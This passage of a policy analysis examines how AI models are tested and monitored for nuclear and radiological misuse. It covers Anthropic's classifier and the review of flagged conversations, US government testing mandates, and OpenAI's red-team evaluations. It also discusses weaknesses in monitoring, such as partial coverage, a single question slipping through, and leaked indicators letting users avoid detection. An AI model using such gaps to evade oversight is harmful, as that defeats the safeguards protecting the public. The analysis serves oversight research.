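The result of zero false positives is harder to interpret. Under the statistical rule of three, an event that never occurs in a run of trials has a true rate no higher than three divided by the number of trials, with 95 percent confidence. For 81 benign prompts, that limit is about 3.7 percent. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of benign prompts would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them. A set of 350 prompts would lower the limit only to about 3.2 percent. Anthropic took its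 result to suggest that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions" as concerning. The test is consistent with that, but it does not rule out the system flagging one such discussion in thirty.

Two features of the test probably made the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic says its synthetic data provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real conversations are often ambiguous. Anthropic also revised its approach between rounds and does not say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to find mistakes. If it reused prompts, some of the improvement may not carry over to other conversations.

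The 96 percent accuracy in the headlines is the least informative figure, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A useless classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73 percent on this test. In real traffic, where almost nobody is trying to build a bomb, one that flagged nothing would score nearly 100 percent.

### The base-rate problem

If people had one million conversations with Claude and ten were concerning, a classifier with a detection rate of 94.8 percent would catch nine or ten of them. Both conversation counts are invented, since Anthropic says only that nuclear conversations are rare. If the classifier also wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the rest, a rate far lower than the August test could establish, it would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its roughly 1,010 flags would then be correct.

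The following table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates. The last column uses the rule of three in reverse to show how many benign prompts a tester would have to run with no false flags to be confident that the rate was no higher than that row's rate.

| False-positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are right | Benign prompts needed to support the rate |
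|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 1 in 3,900 | 81 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 12 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 1 in 2 | 300,000 |

The classifier's flags can be much less reliable in use than in a test, even with the same error rates, because concerning prompts made up most of the test but make up almost none of the traffic. With a false-positive rate of 3.7 percent, it would wrongly flag about three of the 81 benign test prompts and correctly flag about 208 of the concerning ones, so almost 99 percent of its flags would be right. At the same error rates, 1 flag in 3,900 would be right in the million conversations.

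The test's error rate is probably too high for traffic as a whole, because most people use Claude for things like code, essays and recipes, which a nuclear classifier should hardly ever flag. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects and so were much easier to confuse with the concerning ones. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 is about anything nuclear, and the classifier never errs on the others, the million conversations contain 990 benign ones that it could get wrong. At 3.7 percent it would wrongly flag about 37 of them, and about one flag in five would be right. This estimate is probably closer to the truth than the first row of the table, but a company that acted on the flags alone would still mostly be punishing students, engineers and people who follow the news, who had done nothing wrong.

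A classifier usually gives each conversation a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent users but lets more concerning conversations through. The combination of no false positives and about 5 percent misses suggests that Anthropic had already set its threshold with innocent users in mind, though the company has not said so.

### Reviewing the flagged conversations

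The classifier soon produced false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East renewed attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic does not say how many. In the base-rate example, false alarms are spread evenly over time, but a news story can prompt many similar questions at once. The extra flags then arrive in a burst, when reviewers may also have more reason to worry about real attempts.

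Anthropic sorted out these cases with a second stage called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. It had originally developed the technique to watch for misuse after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe the method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A language model first condenses each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), into a structured summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and whether anything happened in the real world as a result. Because the summaries are short, a model can then read hundreds of them at once and write a report on the overall pattern of use, usually that of a single user.

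The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyzes possible harm and cites representative exchanges. The model also assigns the activity to one of several tiers of harm, which determines what human reviewers look at. For the computer-use launch, a reviewer who agreed that the report indicated a likely violation would read the cited exchanges and a random sample. Because summaries of private conversations are also private, Anthropic put them under the same access controls as the original text.

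For nuclear conversations, the advantage of this method is that it preserves context. A question about how quickly a country could enrich uranium looks more suspicious beside five questions about buying equipment than beside five about diplomacy. The first stage loses much of this information because it reduces each conversation to a label or a score. Looking across conversations can also help detect a user who splits a dangerous project into questions that each seem innocent. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a request to click a button on a website, which might be ordinary software testing or part of a fraud against advertisers.

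In the example with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, if this second stage cleared 99 percent of the false flags and kept all the true ones, about 10 false flags would remain beside 9 or 10 true ones. Human reviewers would then find a real problem in nearly half the cases they opened. Nobody has published the stage's actual performance on nuclear conversations. In the computer-use work, human raters found 96 percent of the individual summaries accurate enough to judge harm from and 98 percent complete enough. Those figures concern a different subject and measure the quality of the summaries, not the final decisions.

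The second stage corrects only false alarms because, as Anthropic describes it for nuclear topics, it reviews conversations that the classifier has already flagged. If the classifier misses a concerning conversation, nobody reviews it unless another check picks it up. Anthropic cannot easily count these misses, because its staff would have to read large amounts of unflagged traffic, which Sumers and colleagues reject as impractical and a possible threat to privacy. Anthropic's statement that the classifier performs well on real traffic is therefore much better supported for false alarms than for misses.

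The NNSA cannot fill this gap either. It checked the labels on synthetic prompts, but the arrangement kept user data away from it. Anthropic says that it determined for itself that the conversations in the Middle East cases were harmless. That was presumably easy for questions about the news, but it would be harder for an ambiguous technical conversation, where the person best able to judge is a government specialist who is not supposed to see it. Anthropic has not said whether it would ever ask the NNSA about a real conversation, or what would happen if it found a worrying one. Sumers and colleagues mention warnings and bans as responses to abuse of computer use.

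### Evidence from real use

Anthropic gives one example of the classifier catching concerning content in use, when it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a better check than the synthetic prompts in one way, because the testers had not written their questions with the classifier in mind. But they meant the prompts to be concerning, whereas a real weapons programme would try to hide its purpose. Anthropic does not say how many prompts the testers sent or how many the classifier missed. It also does not report catching a real user who was trying to build a weapon, which would be expected if such users are either extremely rare or careful.

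The deployment was also partial. Anthropic's short announcement says that it had already deployed the classifier on Claude traffic. Its longer account describes the classifier as an experimental addition that monitors "a percentage" of that traffic, but doesn't give the figure. If it were 10 percent, chosen at random, the chance of flagging any single concerning conversation would be about 9.5 percent. Someone who held twenty such conversations would have about an 86 percent chance of being flagged at least once, if the classifier's errors were independent. They might not be, since a user whose phrasing the classifier misses once will probably keep using similar phrasing. Partial monitoring is a reasonable way to try out a new system and might well catch a persistent amateur, but it is not much of a barrier to someone who needs to ask only one question.

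It is also unclear whether the classifier blocks any answers. Salem reported that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations, and that this would withhold information useful for a dirty bomb. Anthropic describes flagging and monitoring conversations, and the indicators it mentions concern the development of nuclear weapons. A real-time classifier could block an answer, but if flags are only reviewed later, Claude has already replied. Based on Anthropic's description, the classifier is better suited to finding users who keep coming back than to withholding a single dangerous answer, and it may not cover radiological risk.

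Anthropic describes its defences against chemical and biological misuse much more fully than its nuclear classifier. According to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), its more capable models have real-time classifier guards. The company tests these through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways round them, and vets users before exempting them. Like Anthropic's later system cards, the report has no category for nuclear risk, and none of its section headings mentions the nuclear classifier. Anthropic says the report covers only its highest-priority threats, so the omission does not mean that the company has switched the classifier off. But the public figures on the classifier's accuracy are still the preliminary ones from August 2025, and Claude's users and abilities have changed a good deal since then.

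### The offer to other companies

A safeguard on one company's model does little to stop a determined user, who can take the same question to a competitor. Anthropic therefore said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It hoped the partnership would be a "blueprint" for any developer wanting to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. In its longer account, Anthropic said it was making "these resources" available to other leading companies. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

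Anthropic does not specify in its posts whether another company would receive a description of the method, the classifier itself, the test prompts or the NNSA's list of indicators. A description would help least, because the method depends on indicators from the government, and the word "blueprint" suggests that each developer would have to ask the NNSA for its own. With a limited number of weapons specialists, the agency could probably provide indicators to a few large companies but not to every small one. If Anthropic shared the list directly, other companies could adopt the method sooner, but more people would know which signs the government looks for, and some might tell users how to avoid those signs.

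The claim that the tool is easy to implement seems right for the classifier itself but too optimistic about the work needed to support it. A company that installed the classifier without a second stage of review would face the many false alarms described in the base-rate example. It would also need to test the classifier on its own traffic, since its customers may ask about nuclear subjects more often than Claude's do, or in different languages. Like any other filter, the classifier would not help a developer that publishes its model's weights.

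The clearest public sign of what followed the offer is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, published five months later, on 30 January 2026. It came out of the Forum's own work on the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials. It mentions classifiers in one sentence, as something developers could use, and links to Anthropic's account. It names no company that had adopted one, and it reports substantial uncertainty about which further measures are needed and whether the AI industry or the nuclear industry should provide them.

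The Frontier Model Forum also describes these classifiers as a way to "flag keywords", a much cruder tool than the one Anthropic reported. A keyword filter would flag almost every conversation about a nuclear crisis in the news. The phrase may only be loose wording, but it doesn't suggest that the Forum's members had studied the method closely.

As of early October 2026, no other developer is publicly known to have adopted the classifier or built its own with the NNSA's help. Some may have done so quietly, because companies often say little about how they monitor users, and announcing a nuclear filter encourages people to test it. Others may have decided that the risk was too small to justify the effort, or may not have wanted a government agency involved in their safeguards. Anthropic made adoption voluntary, and its announcement set no date for it or the Forum to report who had adopted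 the classifier.

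## How the US government gave the NNSA the task of testing AI models

The NNSA began testing Claude in the first half of 2024, some months before the White House formally gave it the job of testing AI models. President Biden set out the task in an executive order of October 2023 and a national security memorandum of October 2024, both of which President Trump has since withdrawn. The agency may well still be testing models, because its ordinary duties to counter proliferation and nuclear terrorism cover this work without a president's order. But the deadlines and reports that Biden required have lapsed, and the published text of Trump's replacement contains nothing equivalent.

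### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan DOE's "AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds" and required the Secretary to carry out the plan as far as the law and the budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to work on models somewhat more capable than existing ones. The Secretary had to consult private AI laboratories and outside evaluators, and to develop guardrails to reduce these risks.

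Biden allowed DOE to do this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". The condition matters because the NNSA also builds weapons. According to *AI*, the Department of Energy's web page on its use of the technology, the NNSA is exploring using AI to speed up the whole process of developing a nuclear weapon. A tool that is good at drawing weapons knowledge out of a model could also be useful for developing weapons.

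The paragraph on evaluation tools did not require companies to hand over their models. Elsewhere in the order, Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Until the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-teaming, those reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events", but they did not have to cover nuclear weapons. The order also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to study how people might misuse AI for CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The White House seems to have considered biology the more urgent problem in 2023, and nuclear risk was one of several subjects for DOE to work on.

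The order's 270-day period ended on 26 July 2024. The pilot with Anthropic began before then and fits the order's instruction to consult private laboratories, so the order may have encouraged it. But the only reason Anthropic gave for the pilot was the government's expertise.

### The 2024 memorandum

The instructions became much more specific on 24 October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25. A memorandum of this kind is an order from the president to federal agencies and does not bind private companies. Section 3.3(f)(iii) gave DOE, "acting primarily through" the NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop the capability to perform rapid systematic testing" of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. It had to coordinate closely with the AI Safety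 Institute and with the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects government networks. The project had to include:

- computer systems for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and secret information about threats;
- automated evaluations, with regular updates;
- an interface through which human experts could red-team a model;
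- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these systems quickly and securely.

In an automated evaluation, software gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. Once experts have written the questions, the NNSA can quickly repeat the test on each new model. But this format doesn't allow follow-up questions, so the NNSA also needed the interface for human testers.

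The last item covered the government's own models, proprietary models, and open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published. The NNSA can download and test an open-weight model without asking anyone. However good its laboratory, it can test a proprietary model only if the developer chooses to provide it. A developer will want strong guarantees before letting a copy of its most valuable asset leave its own computers.

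The memorandum gave DOE 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to use the new capability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model. DOE had to finish them within 30 days of the NNSA receiving the model "at an appropriate classification level", which would be much faster than the Claude pilot. The 30 days began only when the NNSA had the model in a suitable environment, so time spent negotiating access and installing it did not count. A developer could also release a model to the public first and hand it over months later.

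DOE had to test models without significant changes and, "as appropriate", after fine-tuning or other modifications that might improve their performance. Fine-tuning is extra training on chosen examples, and it can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests or improve its knowledge of a subject. A state that stole a model's weights could also fine-tune it. So the White House at least wanted the NNSA to examine what a model could do without its refusals.

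Biden also required DOE to send the president an assessment by 21 July 2025 and at least once a year after that. Each assessment had to summarize every evaluation from the previous twelve months, recommend any corrective action and judge whether the testing methods were good enough. Asking for that judgment was sensible, because a president with no nuclear training could otherwise take a weak test as evidence that a model was safe. The section did not require a public version.

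The memorandum's possible corrective actions included any needed to prevent the unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The White House therefore anticipated that a test might find nuclear secrets in a model, or at least a risk of them. Zhang and Henderson worried about this situation, but the memorandum did not specify what a company would have to do if its commercial model produced such data.

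Apart from the yearly assessment, any agency that tested models had to share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency decided a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer. Under these rules, a serious nuclear warning would go from the NNSA to the Commerce Department and then to the company. Anthropic describes a more direct relationship, in which the NNSA gives the company metrics and guidance.

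The schedule for testing chemical and biological weapons risks was slower, with several agencies given 210 days to write a roadmap for future classified evaluations. The roadmap had to consider how to keep other people from mistaking the tests for weapons development. The NNSA probably got a shorter deadline and a more concrete task because it already had the weapons experts, the classified computers and some experience with Claude.

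### Whether the memorandum is still in force

All three deadlines fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's 2023 order, one of 78 orders and other actions he cancelled through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). NSM-25 was not on the list, but Trump told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from the Biden years and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

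NSM-25 remained in force for almost seventeen months after that. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the NNSA's evaluations of its models were continuing, and in March 2026 the Department of Energy still said on its website that it "leads, via NNSA" the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. The wording is nearly the same as in the department's press release *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), issued the day after Biden signed the memorandum. The web page is good evidence that the department still regarded the testing as its job, but weaker evidence of how much testing took place, since it gives no number of tests and names no models.

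Trump ended NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the memorandum and its associated guidance, so Biden's instruction to the NNSA is no longer in force. DOE had to deliver only one yearly assessment, because the second was not due until July 2026.

The administration may have rescinded the section on testing AI models for nuclear risk only because it was part of NSM-25. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the administration complained that the memorandum had imposed "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerns the NNSA's tests, so the rescission does not look like a decision against them.

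NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers, and its public text mentions neither the NNSA nor tests for nuclear risk. The closest provision gave the Secretary of Energy and three other officials until 3 October to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming. But these partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft and attack, including distillation, where someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Another provision makes the Secretary of War (as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for standard methods of testing AI for national security. The policy behind that provision concerns whether the government's own AI systems are reliable and secure, and a model could easily pass a test of that and still help someone build a bomb.

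Trump also ordered a classified annex, due by 3 September. It could restate the NNSA's task in full, assign it to someone else, or not mention it. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but the nuclear instructions were in the public part, where companies and researchers could read them.

The NNSA can probably go on testing much as before. The rescission of NSM-25 removed an order to test, but the agency's authority to work against nuclear terrorism never came from that memorandum. The pressure to do the work quickly and account for it may be gone, however. Unless the annex contains a similar duty, the White House might not notice if a year passed without a proper evaluation, as it would have under NSM-25.

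NSPM-11 could also affect which companies the government can work with. Agencies must end their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. An agency head may waive this requirement for up to a year, and "test and evaluation arrangements" are among the suggested grounds. An agency could continue to test such a company's models if its head signed a waiver and reported it to the White House within 30 days. The NNSA would need a waiver only if it worked with the company under a contract.

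### CAISI as the contact for companies

Biden's memorandum divided the testing of AI models among agencies by subject and by secrecy. The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the main contact for AI companies and was told to lead voluntary, unclassified tests for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The memorandum excluded nuclear risk from the institute's tests, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE". It assigned classified tests of models' cyber abilities to the NSA.

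Under this division, the institute had to publish guidance on measuring a model's usefulness for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but nobody had to publish similar guidance for nuclear weapons. There are obvious reasons for caution in publishing such guidance, but without it, a small company with no connection to the NNSA would have had little official help in deciding what to test or whether it needed to contact the agency.

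In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He has also made it industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI systems. CAISI's role therefore has the current administration's support, independently of Biden's memorandum, NSM-25. The memorandum set out the NNSA's lead on nuclear risk just as clearly, but there is no equally recent public confirmation of that role.

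The Department of Energy (DOE) and the Commerce Department had already agreed to work together before the memorandum. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) covers work on safe and trustworthy AI, and its definition of DOE includes the NNSA. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the agreement lets DOE's laboratories lend technical expertise to NIST, and the planned work included assessing risks to public safety, particularly to energy security and critical infrastructure. The two departments signed another memorandum of understanding about two years later.

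### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, six days after the public learned of the Claude pilot, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to connect all these agencies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chairs the taskforce, whose subjects include radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. Members contribute experts and equipment, develop new evaluation methods, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

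The taskforce's original members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten of the department's national laboratories as participants. They include Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, so the taskforce has access to the people who design American warheads. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

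TRAINS could spare a company that gives CAISI a model for cyber and biological tests from negotiating a second handover for nuclear tests, because the taskforce gives DOE's experts a way to join work that CAISI has already arranged. But neither announcement describes a nuclear test that the group has carried out. Joining the taskforce also does not entitle a member to see another agency's secrets, so a biologist from the National Institutes of Health, like an engineer at Anthropic, would still have no need to know how a warhead works.

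When NIST announced the TRAINS taskforce, it said the group put Biden's memorandum into practice. NIST updated the announcement on 4 May 2026 to say that the group was still growing, and Trump rescinded the memorandum a month later. The agencies can presumably keep meeting, since such cooperation does not require a presidential order, but NIST's update came too early to show whether they have.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

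On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and carry out related research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that the developers had not released. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

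NIST does not describe any of the evaluations as nuclear, and its announcement does not mention the NNSA, so the figure of 40 is not evidence that the government had checked any model for help with nuclear weapons. The figure also counts evaluations rather than models, so the number of models tested could be much smaller.

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news summary from the same period, reports that the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The summary is not very reliable, because it presents TRAINS as new when it was already eighteen months old, but its list matches the work that Biden had given the institute, with nuclear risk left to DOE.

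The agreements remove some of the obstacles to testing AI models for nuclear risk. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. In principle, a weapons scientist at Los Alamos could therefore question an unreleased Google model on a classified computer with the model's safeguards off, though NIST does not report that anyone has done so.

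The arrangement is voluntary, and outsiders learn very little from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. The 2026 agreements cover more companies, but NIST's announcement contains no commitment to publish results. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, creates a separate voluntary review that focuses on cyber abilities.

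### Money for the NNSA's tests

The clearest public evidence about the NNSA's capacity comes from its request for money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies to replace outdated computer systems. The fund awarded the agency $28.372 million for a project that started in December 2025. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* justifies the project partly on the grounds that limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats".

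Biden had given the NNSA until 21 February 2025 to seek that capability, so about ten months after the deadline the agency apparently still lacked it, or didn't have enough of it. The NNSA was asking for money, which gave it a reason to stress what it couldn't do, and its statement doesn't rule out slower tests like those done on Claude. But the statement is hard to reconcile with DOE's confident description of its lead role, and it is more believable than that description because the agency was admitting a weakness.

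The money also pays for software that tracks wildfires near nuclear sites and for moving a tool that assesses radiological accidents from desktop computers to the cloud. The fund does not publish how much goes to AI, but an equal three-way split would give AI about $9.5 million. The NNSA wants the AI systems for building and deploying its own models as well as for testing. By April 2026 the project had committed about $7.8 million, or 27 percent of the total.

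DOE's budget contains larger sums, but it is hard to connect them to the testing of companies' models. DOE's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $115 million from a 2025 law "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", a description that fits faster warhead simulations at least as well as red-teaming. DOE has also requested $686 million for the NNSA's work on nuclear counterterrorism and incident response in fiscal 2027, up from $531 million in 2026. That programme may include some AI testing, since its specialists study what terrorists might build, but the 29 percent increase is for the whole programme and is not evidence of an increase for AI.

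In the annual defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress restricted how the NNSA may spend its money for AI research, AI programmes and the computers they need. From 2026 onwards, the agency may spend it only in support of its "nuclear security missions". AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*.

Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb almost certainly qualifies, because preventing proliferation and nuclear terrorism is part of the agency's mission. Tests for radiological risk should qualify for the same reason. The limit matters more for other risks. Livermore and Los Alamos employ biologists and computer-security experts as well as weapons designers, and Biden's memorandum had asked DOE for a pilot project on classified chemical and biological tests, but the NNSA would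 now struggle to justify paying for such tests from its own AI budget.

Congress allowed two ways around this restriction. Other parts of DOE, and other agencies, may set up their own national security AI programmes. The NNSA's laboratories may also support such a programme outside DOE if it pays the full cost, including electricity and other overheads, and the work does not interfere with the laboratory's nuclear mission. CAISI, as part of the Commerce Department, could therefore use Livermore's experts for a biological test, but it would have to pay for them. Congress presumably wanted to keep the weapons budget from funding AI research in general. A single classified facility for testing models against every CBRN risk would be convenient for developers, but several agencies would now have to share its cost.

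### Arrangements outside the United States

Section 3.3(f)(iii) of NSM-25 gave foreign governments no role in the nuclear tests, and the TRAINS announcements list only American members. A comparable scheme abroad would probably need a body with access to unreleased models and a weapons establishment that can judge their answers.

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and maintains the country's warheads. The UK is unusually well placed to work with the NNSA because a special agreement, in place since 1958, allows the United States to share Restricted Data with it, including data on weapon design. It is unclear whether the two British bodies test models together, or whether anyone has used the 1958 agreement for this purpose. A classified British programme could run for some time without outsiders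 hearing of it, as the Claude pilot did for about seven months.

France, Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states also have weapons scientists who could check a model's answers, but they would have little reason to share their findings, and an American company could not lawfully give them Restricted Data. Countries without nuclear weapons are more limited. Many have good reactor engineers and radiation specialists who could test a model for radiological risk or for knowledge of civilian nuclear technology. But these countries have no warhead designs to check answers against, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes from helping them make nuclear weapons. If the Japanese or German government worried about nuclear uplift, it would have to test models using open sources or rely on another government's results.

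## OpenAI and other developers: tests built from open sources

Like Germany or Japan, a developer without a government partner can either test its models against public knowledge or wait for someone with a security clearance to test them. OpenAI used public knowledge in 2024 and early 2025, and it published far more about how it tested for nuclear knowledge than Anthropic has. It has long since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date, but they still give a good idea of what a company can learn without classified information.

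### Two sets of questions

OpenAI's (2024) system card for the reasoning model o1 describes two sets of multiple-choice questions. The larger has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, focused on topics that matter for proliferation. The smaller has 87 harder questions that require calculation, links between fields, and tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up on the job. OpenAI described this set as covering "unclassified but potentially sensitive information". Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, wrote both sets.

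Multiple-choice tests suit testers without a security clearance. An expert who confirms that a model's written answer is right may create a nuclear secret, but on a multiple-choice test the model only picks an option, and the test's author has already used open sources to determine which one is right. Software can mark the whole test in minutes. But such a test cannot reveal anything its author didn't know, and a mistake in the open literature may end up in the answer key.

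OpenAI used the same questions on at least three more systems over the next three months, including deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports.

| Model | Date of system card | 222 general questions | 87 expert questions | Conversations with nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | about 74% | 70% | 42 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | about 74% | about 60% | 123 |
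| Deep research | February 2025 | 77% | 74% | none reported |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 74% | 9 points above GPT-4o | none reported |

The figures marked "about" are estimates because OpenAI often gave only the difference between two models' scores, which the table treats as percentage points. On that reading, the older GPT-4o scored about 54 percent on the general questions, about 20 points below o1.

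The models' level of knowledge is harder to judge. If each question had four options, a model that could answer 60 percent of the questions and guessed the rest would score 70 percent. The cards also report no human score for either nuclear set, so a reader cannot tell whether 74 percent is the level of a good student or a specialist. For a comparable set of biology questions, OpenAI reported that the median expert scored 57 percent and a group of experts reached 80 percent by consensus.

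The smaller set also has too few questions for fine comparisons. If the 87 questions are a sample of all those Hecla might have asked, a score of 70 percent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Deep research answered about three more questions correctly than o1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The mixture of topics is a bigger problem for assessing knowledge of nuclear weapons. OpenAI counted nine topics in the smaller set, although it listed ten, and most concern radiological harm: dispersal devices, sabotage, and ways of obtaining radioactive sources. Only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are plainly about nuclear weapons. If the ten topics had equal shares, those two would account for about 17 questions. A system could then get all 17 wrong and still score 74 percent by answering 64 of the other 70 correctly. Deep research almost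 certainly did better than that on the nuclear questions, but readers can't confirm this from the published total. A score for each topic would have helped a good deal, and OpenAI could probably have published these scores without revealing any questions.

### Conversations with experts

For o1, OpenAI also had nine nuclear and radiological specialists question a version of the model it had not trained to refuse. A senior member of its national security team found them, and OpenAI screened them for experience in industry and government. They learned the company's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), passed a 20-question quiz on them, and then rated each of their conversations. Of 42 conversations, 32 received a final rating of Low and 10 of Medium. On the same scale, OpenAI rated o1 Medium in biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

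The experts had initially rated four of the 42 conversations High. OpenAI sent those to other experts, who lowered all four ratings. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports a similar exercise with ten experts recruited by the data company Scale. They held 123 conversations and initially rated 61 of them Low, 54 Medium and 8 High. Later reviewers lowered all eight High ratings.

OpenAI describes extra reviews only for ratings of High or above. Those reviews are sensible, but they give reviewers a chance to correct experts who overrate the risk and no similar chance to correct those who underrate it. Underrating seems at least as likely, because the important facts in this field are secret. An expert without a clearance may not recognize a dangerous answer, and a former weapons designer may not be free to explain a higher rating.

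OpenAI gave o1 a final rating of Low for nuclear and radiological weapons after the version meant for the public refused all the prompts that had drawn Medium or High ratings, so the final rating mostly reflects refusals. The experts rated almost a quarter of the conversations with the unrestricted version Medium, and their ratings are better evidence of o1's knowledge.

The two kinds of test also ranked the models' risk differently. o3-mini scored about ten points lower than o1 on the expert multiple-choice questions, but raters gave a Medium rating to at least 44 percent of its conversations, compared with 24 percent for o1. The gap in ratings may reflect the raters more than the models, since OpenAI used a differently recruited group for each model.

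### What OpenAI said it could not test

OpenAI wrote in the o1 system card that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that this limited its ability to assess "certain steps in the weapons development process". It said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's help, both on how a weapon is developed and on how nuclear and radiological material is secured. OpenAI believed that o1 could not meaningfully help develop nuclear or radiological weapons, but added that this judgment was limited by what it could test.

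The second gap concerns how sites guard their material, which a thief or saboteur needs to know. Restricted Data covers weapon design, while information about site security falls under other rules. Hecla could write general questions about theft and sabotage, but he could not fairly test whether a model had worked out the weak points in a real facility's protection unless he had access to its security plans.

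OpenAI repeated the statement almost word for word in the next three cards. In February 2025, its *Deep research System Card* added a second argument, that physical steps matter a great deal because fissile material and the plants that make it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* contains the same passage.

The physical argument is strong for a terrorist group that wants to enrich its own uranium. It is weaker for a state that already has the plants or a group that has stolen material, since either might lack the very knowledge a model could supply. It hardly applies to a dirty bomb, because radioactive sources are easier to obtain. OpenAI seems to have known this, since its own questions covered acquiring such sources.

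Both February cards list only the two question sets, with no conversations with nuclear experts. Deep research scored higher on the nuclear questions than any earlier OpenAI system, but as far as its card shows, OpenAI tested it less thoroughly than o1. Biosecurity experts did question deep research, and OpenAI analysed 31 scenarios for designing new biological threats.

The federal government also tested some of these models. The US AI Safety Institute examined a version of o1 before its release, but by then President Biden's memorandum had left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy.

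### The 2025 Preparedness Framework

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to "Research Categories", a lower tier of its safety policy. An earlier version had tracked all CBRN threats as a single category. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps biological and chemical weapons as a "Tracked Category", along with cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

Under the new policy OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

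- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
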